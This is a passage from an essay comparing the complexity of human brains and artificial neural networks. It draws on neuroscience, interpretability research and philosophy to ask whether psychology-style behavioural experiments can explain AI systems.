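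How complex a neuron looks also depends on how much of its behaviour a model has to reproduce. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the Izhikevich model, which can reproduce many of the rhythms in which neurons fire with just four adjustable parameters. However, the model cannot predict how a particular pattern of inputs across the dendrites will affect the cell.

### Do brains use what their neurons can do?

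A cell that can combine its inputs in complicated ways may rarely do so in a living animal. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested this on recordings of thousands of neurons in mice and 128 in the worm *C. elegans*. Lynn modeled each neuron with the equivalent of a simple artificial unit, which turns a weighted sum of other neurons' activity into a probability of firing. This kind of unit cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as whether exactly one of two is active.

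In the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, the models explained more than 90 per cent of the variability of a typical neuron, using 214 of the 1,485 recorded neurons. In the visual cortex they explained 91 per cent, using 108 of more than 11,000 inputs. They also predicted nearly all the correlations among groups of three, four and five neurons, which Lynn had not used to fit them. In the worm they explained 62 per cent.

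This is good evidence that interactions between inputs add little to what an observer can predict about these recordings, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the cells. Lynn's "inputs" are the recorded neurons that best predict a cell, and these need not have synapses on it. Two unconnected neurons will predict each other well if the same unrecorded neuron drives both. The hippocampal recordings also lump together all activity within 30 milliseconds, while Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict single milliseconds. A neuron can therefore be easy to predict most of the time even if it is hard to imitate in detail.

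*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) similarly notes that models without dendrites, ion channels or precisely timed pulses have been surprisingly successful at explaining what single neurons respond to, though it doubts that this will hold everywhere. By contrast, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that simulated human neurons are harder for a network to imitate than the corresponding rat neurons at every depth tested. It attributes this to larger dendrites and stronger NMDA effects.

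More complex units can at least be useful. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks out of the units with fading memory and tested whether a fixed number of parameters was better spent on more units or on more complex ones. The networks had to add spoken digits or predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Units of intermediate complexity did best on both tasks. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters for the text task, the best network went from 512 units with 15 memory values each to 1,024 units with 25. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore divide them very differently between the units and the wiring, so counting the parameters in only one of these is a poor measure of the whole network.

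### Variety, modules and feedback

The brain's greater variety of parts is harder to measure than its size. Researchers have sorted the roughly 139,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain into more than 8,400 types, an average of about 17 neurons per type. A 2023 atlas of the human brain, which groups cells by their active genes, has either 461 or 3,313 clusters, depending only on how finely its makers divided the cells. There is no agreed way to sort the units of a trained transformer into types that could be compared with cell types.

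Neuromodulators, chemicals that spread more widely in the brain, can change how whole circuits respond for seconds or minutes. The neuroscientist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that there was no obvious place to put them in an artificial network. The magazine also reports preliminary work by Srikanth Ramaswamy's group, which found that artificial networks learned better when their neurons could fire at different rates, so at least some of the brain's variety may help it process information.

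Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. A common score takes the share of connections that fall within groups and subtracts the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. If a network has two equal groups, random placement would put half the connections within groups, so a network with 80% of its connections within groups scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Researchers can calculate this for a brain's wiring map or an artificial network's weights, but the result depends on how they draw the groups and whether they count weak connections. A score for a brain whose nodes are whole regions is not comparable with one for a network whose nodes are single units.

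Some artificial networks are designed with modules. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", in which a small part of the network selects which of many blocks, called experts, will process each token. This is why it uses so few of its parameters at a time. An expert need not specialise in a subject that a person would recognise, since the division mainly saves computing power.

Feedback is common throughout the brain, where later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. In a standard transformer, signals pass through the layers in one direction for each token. The model then adds the token it has produced to its input and runs again, which creates a loop through the text rather than between layers. Other artificial networks have loops between their units, including those Spieler and colleagues built in 2026. Once those networks had enough connections from the input, nearly all further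 improvement came from adding connections among the units.

### Many features in the same units

A single unit in an artificial network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it makes the network's organisation harder to describe. He and colleagues compare polysemanticity with mixed selectivity in the brain, where one neuron responds to several aspects of a task. Networks represent features of their input, such as an edge or the name of a city. A leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units.

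A simple example is two units that have to represent three features, each with its own pair of values.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the feature's value for that unit, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the units hold 1 and 0. The sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so the next layer detects only A. If A and B are both present, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87. The results are about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for C, which are the right features at half their proper strength. Two units can therefore represent three features without error as long as the features appear one at a time.

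Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this when features are rarely present together. The following year they separated the activity of a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. But this count depends on how many features the researchers chose in advance to look for, and choosing a larger number gives more and finer features. So nobody knows how many features a network really has, or whether a brain of the same size would have more.

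Superposition makes a network's size a weaker guide to its organisation. A network can represent far more things than it has units, and a map of its connections doesn't show which of a unit's several roles each connection serves.

### Wiring maps

For a long time, researchers had complete wiring maps of only very small nervous systems. Nowinski lists the larva of the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis*, with 177 neurons and about 6,600 connections, and *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. To make such a map, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one slice to the next.

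In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell responded to with what it was connected to. Both projects used artificial networks for most of the tracing.

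A human brain is more than a million times the size of the MICrONS sample. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain with the methods once used for the fly would take 17 million years, though newer techniques are much faster. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues also expect a simulation of the brain in full biophysical detail to be many years away.

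Kimi K3 has about 56,000 times as many connections as the fly's brain. The fly has about as many synapses as a mid-sized image classifier has weights, yet it can walk, fly, find food and court a mate. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* used a map of the fly's wiring to help explain some of this behavior, tracing the circuits the fly uses to keep track of its direction. It also discusses what level of understanding is possible for large networks, biological or artificial. A wiring map alone is not enough to explain what a circuit does, as researchers had already found with the worm.

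### Thirty neurons in a crab's stomach

The clearest case, and one of the smallest, is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters. It drives the muscles that grind food with teeth inside the stomach and then filter it. The ganglion keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. Researchers had worked out most of its connections by the 1980s, but they are still studying how it works.

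One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about once a second. A group of pacemaker cells fires and inhibits the other cells. When the pacemakers stop firing, a second group recovers and fires, followed by a third, and then the cycle begins again. The wiring map shows which cells inhibit which, but not how fast the rhythm runs or why one group recovers before another, since both depend on the ion channels in each cell and the strengths of the synapses.

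In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified version of the circuit with three model neurons. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About a fifth produced something like the pyloric rhythm, and more than 400,000 matched the timing measured in real lobsters. Some of these combinations were very different, so knowing the wiring and the rhythm is not enough to work out the cell properties and synapse strengths in a particular animal.

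Dozens of neuromodulators reach these neurons, and they can change the speed of a rhythm, stop it, or make a neuron switch from one rhythm to another. The same 30 cells with the same connections therefore act as several different circuits. Researchers can explain much of this, and the ganglion is among the best understood circuits in any animal, but it has taken them decades of experiments.

A system's size is a poor guide to how hard it will be to explain, though a larger system takes more work to map. Suppose a network has a million inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and every weight is one millionth. Its output is the photograph's average brightness. That explains the network completely, even though it has over 100 times as many connections as the worm's nervous system. Lynn's simple models did worst on the worm's brain, the smallest they were tried on, although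 the worm recordings covered nearly all of each neuron's possible inputs.

The table compares a human brain with Kimi K3 on each measure.

| Measure | Which is more complex? | Is there an accepted measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: number of connections | Brain, by roughly 10 to 1,000 times | Yes for counting each; none for equating a synapse with a parameter |
| Complexity of a single unit | Brain | No; imitation gives only an upper bound |
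| Description length | Unknown | Exactly defined, but impossible to compute in general |
| Organisation: variety of parts | Brain | No; the number of types depends on where researchers draw the lines |
| Organisation: modularity | Unknown | Scores exist, but none comparable across the two |
| Organisation: feedback | Brain | No |
| Organisation: features sharing units | Unknown | No |

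## What complexity would imply for explanation

If an artificial network matched the human brain in size, description length and organisation, that could be a reason to expect that psychologists can explain the network, or a reason to doubt that anyone can.

### Two opposite conclusions

The hopeful argument extends the case that Taylor and Taylor make for running psychological experiments on machines.

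1. The human mind is a complex system, and psychologists cannot observe its processes directly.
2. They have explained a good deal of human behaviour anyway, by running experiments.
3. Some artificial network is as complex as a human brain, and nobody can read its processes off its parts.
4. Psychologists' methods should therefore explain the network's behaviour too.

Taylor and Taylor compare networks with minds because both are black boxes. Their argument doesn't require the two to be equally complex, but the claim about complexity seems to strengthen it, since methods that work on a brain should also work on anything no more complex.

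The doubtful argument starts from the same supposition.

1. People can follow an explanation only if it is fairly short.
2. The more complex a system is, the more a short explanation has to leave out.
3. In a network as complex as a brain, a short explanation would leave out most of what determines the network's behaviour.
4. People therefore cannot understand such a network.
5. Since the brain is just as complex, they cannot understand human behaviour either.

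Sarkar (2022) argues for the first two premises in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* In *How Can Behavior Be Understood if Its Explanation is Not Comprehended?*, Rakover (2022) uses a different argument to reach a milder version of the last point, that psychology may be near its limits.

The two arguments rest on different views of psychology's record. If psychologists have explained a good deal of human behaviour, their success is a counterexample to the doubtful argument, unless understanding a system takes much more than explaining a good deal of what it does.

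### Why psychology works on people

Psychologists may succeed for reasons other than the one assumed in the hopeful argument, that their methods can handle complexity. Human brains all follow roughly the same plan, and people have similar bodies, a shared evolutionary history and a long childhood. Psychologists are also people, and they inherited words such as "attention" and "memory" that people had used to describe one another for centuries.

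Even the statistics depend on the shared plan. Suppose a psychologist gives Donders's tasks to 40 students and finds that choosing a hand takes 60 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The 95 per cent margin of error is 2.02 × 40 / √40, or about 13 milliseconds, so the true average is probably between 47 and 73. The psychologist can apply that range to people who weren't tested only if their minds are like the students'.

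Taylor and Taylor note this assumption and say it cannot hold in artificial intelligence, where designs differ as much as engineers can make them. An average over 40 image classifiers is little help in predicting how one with a new layout will behave. They advise researchers to treat each network as an individual and to sample test items rather than networks. In their own study of how a network handles odd scenes, they treated the differences among 62 scenes as the random variation. The result applied to new scenes shown to the same network, but not to other networks.

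This is less of a loss than it sounds for a widely used system, because millions of people may use exact copies of one trained network. A finding about one copy holds for all of them if they run with the same settings, an advantage psychologists have never had with human subjects. However, the finding may no longer hold when the company releases a new version.

Taylor and Taylor distinguish between transferring psychology's methods and transferring its findings. They see no reason to expect an AI system to behave like a person unless its designers modelled it on the human brain or mind, and perhaps not even then. But they regard the methods as ways to learn about cognition in general. For example, adults can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. This is no reason to expect the same limit in a chatbot, but an experimenter can look for the chatbot's limit in the same way, by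 giving it longer and longer lists until it starts to make mistakes.

The distinction between methods and findings is sound, but concepts fall somewhere between the two. An experimenter who tests memory by lengthening a list has already assumed that length is what matters and that the system has something worth calling a memory. Donders's method, which subtracts one reaction time from another, likewise assumes that harder tasks take longer. A standard image classifier does the same number of calculations for every picture, so easy and hard pictures take the same time and the difference is zero. To use reaction times, Taylor and Taylor needed a network that can stop at an early layer once its confidence is high enough.

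Research on animals shows that the hidden premise is only partly true. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago, and their brains have very different layouts, yet psychologists have run successful experiments on octopuses after adapting the tasks. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, mentions a similar step for machines, the Animal-AI Olympics, which tests AI systems on dozens of tasks from animal research. So psychologists need a subject whose behaviour follows regularities that a manageable set of concepts can capture, but it doesn't have to be built like a human. A network could be as complex as a brain and still lack such regularities.

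### Rakover's explanatory limit

Rakover is mainly concerned with AI models that psychologists use as theories of human behaviour, such as a network that predicts how people recognise faces. Cognitive psychology grew out of comparing the mind to a computer, and the comparison is useful only if somebody understands the computer. Rakover imagines Isaac, a clockwork robot that can pour tea and sign its name. A diagram of Isaac's springs and gears explains the robot completely, so Isaac at least suggests one way a person might pour tea. But the models that now predict human behaviour best are networks that their makers cannot explain. Rakover takes this as a warning that cognitive psychology may be approaching the limit of what it can explain, though better models may come.

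Rakover also doubts that a second program can help by explaining the network. If psychologists can understand the second program and it predicts everything the network predicts, they no longer need the network. If its predictions fail, it hasn't explained the network. This is a fair point about theories of human behaviour, but the first outcome would be a success, because psychologists would have a theory they could understand and might never have found without the network. The argument has little force for AI systems that are not theories of anything, such as a bank's loan system. Customers want that system explained because the bank uses it to make decisions about them.

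Rakover argues against Taylor and Taylor that psychology uses the same scientific method that produced these incomprehensible networks, so it is unclear how that method could make them comprehensible. But a method that produces something can also help explain it. Farmers bred peas for thousands of years without knowing how traits were inherited, and Gregor Mendel then worked out the basic rules by breeding peas.

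Rakover accepts that understanding comes in degrees. At the low end, a researcher knows which units are active when a network gives a certain answer. At the high end, the researcher knows the detailed mechanism that leads from input to output. A good psychological experiment falls in between. It shows which feature of the input caused the answer, and under what conditions that feature stops causing it. Rakover's case against the high end was explicitly about the state of research in 2022.

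### How much can an explanation leave out?

Sarkar describes an explanation as a translation from the language of computation into the language of practice, and as a lossy compression, which permanently discards information. Too much detail overwhelms people, so explanations cannot keep growing as models do. A 500-word page takes up about 24,000 bits. A network with 50 million 32-bit weights takes up 67,000 times as much, and Kimi K3, even at 4 bits per weight, takes up more than 460 million times as much.

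These ratios compare sizes, which is the wrong measure here because one sentence can fully describe the network that averages a million pixels. A one-page explanation is bound to lose information only if the network's shortest complete description is longer than a page. That is probably true of every large language model, but the number of parameters doesn't prove it.

A good explanation can also leave out almost all the detail. One of Sarkar's examples is an employee who is late because the bus was cancelled. This explanation omits almost everything that happened in the employee's brain that morning, but it gives a cause and lets us predict that the employee will be on time when the bus runs. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so they need to know only what made the difference.

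The conclusion of the doubtful argument therefore does not follow from its third premise. Short explanations of a brain-sized network would leave out most of what determines its behaviour, but people could still explain many particular things it does. Sarkar similarly expects satisfactory explanations in some conditions and none in others.

Sarkar also thinks it matters less than it seems if models grow complex faster than people can explain them, because most uses of AI are mundane and people can benefit from a model before anyone can explain it. For centuries, for example, astronomers made accurate predictions by assuming that the planets moved in circles upon circles around the Earth. The argument is less reassuring for medical diagnosis or criminal sentencing, where Sarkar agrees that explanation is essential. Sarkar expects companies to use the same large models for these decisions as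 for mundane tasks.

### Are human decisions just as opaque?

People often misreport the reasons for their decisions, yet critics often fault networks for being unable to give the real reasons for theirs. Buckner accuses these critics of "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability.

In one of Buckner's examples, researchers find out what a network's unit responds to by adjusting an image step by step until the unit is as active as possible. With Google's image classifier Inception, this produced strange mixtures such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", and some people concluded that the network saw the world in an alien way. Other researchers then applied the technique to neurons in a living monkey and got similarly strange images. People don't know what would most excite a single neuron in their own visual cortex, so it is unfair to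 expect a network's units to make more sense.

Buckner also distinguishes two senses of "why", since someone may be asking what caused a system's action or what justified it. An answer to one question may be useless for the other. In one experiment, researchers recorded the reasons people gave while playing the video game *Frogger*, then trained a program to attach similar reasons to the moves of a network playing the same game. People preferred these reasons to reports that were closer to the real causes.

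This is a good reply to anyone who rejects networks for a fault that people share, though Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines. It gives less support to the hopeful argument. Even if people cannot see the causes of their own decisions, psychologists may still be able to find them, since experiments do not depend on the subject's own account.

The reasons people give can also shape their later behavior, which Buckner's comparison leaves out. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has made a commitment. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to act on the reason she gave, even if it wasn't her real reason at the time. Philosophers call this effect "mindshaping".

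Some experiments support the idea that a stated reason can be false about the past and still help predict what a person will do next. In one, psychologists tricked people into defending the choice of a face they had not chosen, and many of them picked that face when asked to choose again later. In another, researchers gave people false feedback about their answers to a political question. The resulting change of opinion was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

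A separate program that explains a classifier's decisions has no such influence on the classifier. Suppose a system for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explaining program attributes its predictions to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will fit the predictions often enough to look convincing, and it will stay wrong until an engineer corrects it.

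So human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions, though perhaps not usually. People often fail to act in line with the reasons they give, and there seem to be no experiments that directly compare how well explanations of human and machine decisions predict later ones. The contrast is also weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot's earlier words become part of its input. A reason it has given can therefore affect the rest of that conversation, though normally not a new one.

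### Is simplification the price of understanding?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a more general reason for doubt, based on models of how the brain controls the arm. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published a simple way to estimate the direction of an arm movement from the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. Each neuron fires most when the arm moves in its preferred direction. In this method, each neuron gets an arrow in that direction, the arrow is longer the more the neuron fires, and the arrows are added together. If a "right" neuron fires 30 extra pulses a second and an "up" neuron fires 10, the combined arrow points to the right and about 18 degrees upwards.

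This method misrepresents the brain in several ways, but anyone can understand it. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues did the same job more accurately with an artificial network that is much harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that models of the brain can be either very intelligible or very accurate, but not both. Writing out the network's equations would not make it easier to understand, because they would be nonlinear and have far too many terms for anyone to see the effect of changing one.

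In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, an exchange with Figdor, Chirimuuta says that people cannot make sense of relationships among more than about ten dimensions, or independent quantities. The brain probably uses more than ten for many tasks, so neuroscientists can have partial theories that each cover a few quantities, but never one theory that covers everything.

Figdor objects that a simplified account can still be accurate about what it includes. A tourist map leaves out most of a town but puts the landmarks in the right places. Figdor also questions whether an explanation has to be something people can understand. Anyone who defines an explanation as an account people can follow can't make this second objection, but the point about maps still holds and is consistent with Chirimuuta's conclusion. Psychologists already work with partial theories, such as separate theories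 of attention and memory. Even if no single theory can cover everything a network does, researchers may be able to explain its behaviours one at a time.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that scientists must choose between prediction and understanding. They argue that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand something else. In their example, a quantity depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice uses a better model with all five, but she forgets one factor and sometimes mixes up the multipliers.

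Suppose, using invented figures, that the true formula is 0.8*a* + 0.9*b* + 0.7*c* + 0.2*d* + 0.1*e*, and that the factors are 2, 1, 6, 5 and 3, so the right answer is 8.0. Bob adds the first two factors and gets 3. Alice swaps the first two multipliers and leaves out the last factor, but still gets 7.8. Crook and Kästner say that Alice understands the quantity better, although Bob has the better grasp of his own model.

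The example shows that a rough grasp of a good model can be better than a perfect grasp of a bad one. But this depends on Alice having a formula to grasp. Someone who just read predictions off a network would do better than both of them and understand nothing. Crook and Kästner would agree, since by their definition understanding also includes answering a range of questions about the phenomenon and knowing how to change it. They accept that whether complex models provide this is an empirical question.

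They think a complex model did so in one study. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to hold items in memory during a delay. Some of the networks had connections whose strength changed briefly with use, as it does at real synapses. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections got worse more gradually as they lost connections, and their activity was more like that in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory by comparing the two designs, without having to explain every weight.

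In that study, the networks were tools for understanding the brain. Researchers who study artificial cognition want to understand the network itself, so they need a further model of it as their tool. Alice's advantage can then apply again, because partly understanding a good model of the network may be more useful than fully understanding a crude one.

### Kinds of opacity

A network can be opaque for several reasons, and greater complexity makes only some of them worse. Crook and Kästner distinguish between having no explanation and having one that isn't simple. Training sets a network's weights without explaining them. Researchers may be able to work out an explanation afterwards but still find it too complicated to follow. Crook and Kästner also mention uncertainty about how a model's internal structure relates to what it models.

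Sarkar adds that training data may be private, deleted or too large to examine. Checking the labels of ImageNet's 14 million images at 30 seconds each, eight hours a day, would take one person 40 years. Without the data, researchers may be able to say what a network does but not how it came to do it.

| What is missing | Does greater complexity make it worse? |
|---|---|
| Access, because the owner keeps the weights secret | No |
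| A ready-made explanation, because training set the weights | No, small trained networks lack one too |
| A simple explanation | Yes, if the description length grows |
| A known relation between the model and what it represents | Not necessarily |
| Training data that people can examine | Only if the larger network needs more data |

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard considers five common properties of these networks and argues that each of two kinds of opacity comes from only one of them. If so, at least three of the five properties cause neither kind.

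Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, suggests that networks are becoming hard to understand in much the same way as brains, and that opacity may be a natural feature of complex systems. This applies to the lack of a simple explanation, but not to the other rows of the table. For example, a company could end the secrecy by publishing its weights.

### How hard is it to reverse-engineer a network?

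Researchers who have every weight in a network still have to find the parts that matter. Computer scientists have studied how hard this search is. They represent the network as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows that show which parts feed into others. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a circuit as any part of this graph and describes the usual aim as finding the smallest circuit for a given task, judged by a measure of performance.

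Suppose a small network must switch on its output for each of six photographs. It has five hidden units, and the output switches on if at least one of them is active.

| Hidden unit | Photographs that activate it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

A researcher looking for a small circuit might switch off one unit at a time and leave it off if the network still works. If the researcher switches off A, the other units still cover all six photographs. If B is then switched off too, C, D and E still cover them. All three of these units are needed to do so, so the researcher stops with a circuit of three units, even though A and B would have been enough by themselves.

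The only sure way to find the smallest circuit may be to test a huge number of combinations of units. With 60 hidden units there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and testing a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. Switching off units one at a time takes at most 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 tests but may miss the smallest circuit.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these tests, but probably no method works quickly for every network. Finding the fewest groups that together include everyone is a problem called set cover. Anyone can turn a set-cover problem into a network like the one above, with one hidden unit for each group, so a fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would also solve every set-cover problem quickly. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that a fast method for set cover would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Unless P = NP, then, the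 search is intractable, meaning that any method that always finds the smallest circuit needs time that, on some networks, grows faster than any fixed power of their size.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of the search in 2025. They proved that many are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough, but they also found more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

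These worst-case results show that some networks are hard, but the networks people actually train may not be among them. The proof that human-like cognition is intractable to learn had the same weakness. Training is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden units and one output unit, each either on or off. Deciding whether any weights would make such a network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, and so as hard as set cover, but engineers train far larger networks every day.

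Training artificial neural networks works partly because they have more units than the task needs, which gives training more ways to succeed. That doesn't obviously help anyone explain the network afterwards, because extra units also mean more combinations to search. So the success of training is encouraging, but it doesn't show that trained networks are easy to reverse-engineer.

Researchers can also change the question. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* avoids part of the search by giving each connection a number instead of marking it as in or out of the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

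The smallest circuit may not be the best explanation. Units A and B can do the task on their own, and so can C, D and E, but the trained network uses all five. A researcher who found only one of these circuits would wrongly expect the network to fail at the task if that circuit were damaged.

Psychological experiments avoid this search because they don't require anyone to identify the parts, but in the worst case they can also require a huge number of trials. A network might label every picture correctly unless 30 particular pixels form one exact pattern of black and white. Those pixels can form about a billion patterns, so even an experimenter who knew which pixels to vary would need about half a billion trials, on average, to find the one that makes the network fail.

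## Behavioural experiments on AI systems

In a behavioural experiment, the experimenter guesses which part of an input matters, varies that part under controlled conditions, and infers the hidden process from the output. This way, the experimenter does not need to try a billion patterns.

Taylor and Taylor describe an experiment that engineers at the chip company NVIDIA ran on PilotNet, a network that turned pictures of the road into steering angles. Activity in the network's later layers correlated with certain pixels, mostly outlines at ground level. The engineers shifted those pixels, or all the others, or the whole picture. Shifting the outlines changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole picture did, while shifting everything else changed it very little. The correlation had only suggested that the outlines guided the steering, and the experiment supported this with a test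 that could have refuted it.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a system answers correctly. Suppose two image classifiers both score 80 per cent on 1,000 photographs, half taken by day and half by night. One gets 400 right in each half. The other gets all 500 daytime photographs right but only 300 of the night ones. Infinite Faculty's *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* counts looking past overall accuracy in this way among the most useful habits cognitive scientists bring to AI. The breakdown doesn't prove that darkness causes the second classifier's errors, because people may photograph different things at night. An experimenter would test this by darkening the daytime photographs and seeing whether accuracy falls.

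A benchmark can show that a network does a task as well as a person without showing that it does the task in the same way.

### Taylor and Taylor's four steps

Taylor and Taylor propose that researchers document a behaviour, infer its cause, find the conditions under which it stops, and then alter the system to see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Documenting a behaviour means showing that it is real and varies with something, such as the task or the training data. Finding its limits helps rule out rival explanations and helps users anticipate when a system may fail. In one study of five face-recognition programs, researchers gradually blurred the photographs, lowered their contrast or added noise. They expected the deep networks to do best throughout. A deep network called VGG-Face did do best in most conditions, but OpenBR, which uses features designed by hand,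 beat several other deep networks over a wide range of conditions.

Taylor and Taylor regard altering a system as the strongest test of an explanation of its behaviour, but psychologists can almost never alter the brains of the people they study. One of their examples is UNREAL, an artificial agent that outperformed people on many visual tasks but was worse at making out fine detail. Its developers guessed that it would learn about large objects at the expense of small ones. When they rewarded it for pointing to the object on the left, it learned more slowly if the other object was large. They then added a filter modelled on the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, and the agent did better in detailed scenes. This fits the explanation, though a sharper view might have helped for other reasons.

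Henderson and Serences made a more exact prediction. An image network they studied had more units tuned to horizontal and vertical lines than to slanted ones, and they suspected that its training photographs caused this. When they retrained the network on tilted photographs, the preference tilted by the same angle. This is stronger evidence than a general improvement, which could have many causes, because few rival explanations predict a particular angle.

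Anyone who can choose an AI system's inputs and record its outputs can document a behaviour, look for its cause and find its limits. Altering the system requires access to its weights or training, which most companies don't give.

### Timing a network's answers

In *Response Time Analysis for Explainability of Visual Processing in CNNs*, Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor (2020) applied Donders's idea to MSDNet, a 38-layer image classifier with exits at layers 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38. At each exit, a small classifier outputs a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first exit where the confidence reaches a threshold and outputs that exit's label, which saves computing time on easy pictures.

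Suppose the network takes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 milliseconds to reach its five exits, and its confidence for a photograph of a chair is 0.4 at the first exit, 0.7 at the second and 0.95 at the third. With a threshold up to 0.4, the network answers in 10 milliseconds. It takes 20 milliseconds with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7, and 30 with one between 0.7 and 0.95. A graph of response time against threshold therefore rises in steps. Across many pictures, every response time is one of the same five values.

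In their later paper, Taylor and Taylor wrote that the five plateaus could occur only if the network had exactly five exits. In principle, anyone could have worked this out by timing the network, without seeing the code. The inference works because MSDNet meets an assumption that is problematic with people: its layers run in a fixed order and take about the same time for every picture, and running the later ones doesn't change the earlier ones.

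The plateaus show that processing ends at five distinguishable moments, but they don't prove that the network has five exits along one path. An exit that no picture used would leave no plateau, and two exits very close together might look like one. Five separate networks of different sizes, each handling pictures of a certain difficulty, could also produce five response times. To infer five exits along one path, the experimenter must already suspect that kind of architecture. Taylor and colleagues knew the architecture and recorded the confidence at every exit, which a customer normally couldn't see. Their study shows that the method can work, but they didn't use it to discover an architecture they knew nothing about.

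The researchers also used the timings to find out what was difficult for the network. It took an average of 27.4 milliseconds for photographs from ImageNet and 39.8 milliseconds for those from ObjectNet, a collection that shows common objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. The two collections differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which difference slowed the network down.

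A better controlled experiment used 62 indoor scenes, each photographed in four versions. One scene showed a pot in a pile of dishes, a clock in the same place, the pot stuck to the dishwasher door, or the clock stuck there. Taylor and colleagues correctly predicted that the wrong object would slow the network but the wrong position would not, because the network had learned only to recognise objects. If the choice of object made no difference, a slowdown that large would still occur about 3 per cent of the time. The slowdown disappeared in photographs of the same scenes without the pot or the clock, so the backgrounds had not caused it.

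This is modest evidence about one network. A version of MSDNet trained with a different method showed no such effect, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to its better early exits. They also could not tell at which stage the wrong object caused the delay. Their follow-up, *Neural Response Time Analysis* (2021), extends the method to ordinary classifiers, but it requires first converting them so that their processing time varies with the input, which an outsider can't do.

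### A cat with an elephant's skin

People recognise a cat mainly by its shape, and researchers long assumed that image classifiers did too. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with a cue conflict, an old method in psychology in which two sources of information point to different answers. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using a program that repaints one picture with the textures of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images.

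| | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | about 81% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the network on photographs whose textures had all been replaced with those of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. The architecture stayed the same, so the original preference for texture came from the training photographs rather than the architecture. The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blurring.

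The experiment became the standard way to compare human and machine vision, but it has several faults. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in its images often includes colours and bits of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as retraining on repainted pictures did, which supports the criticism about backgrounds.

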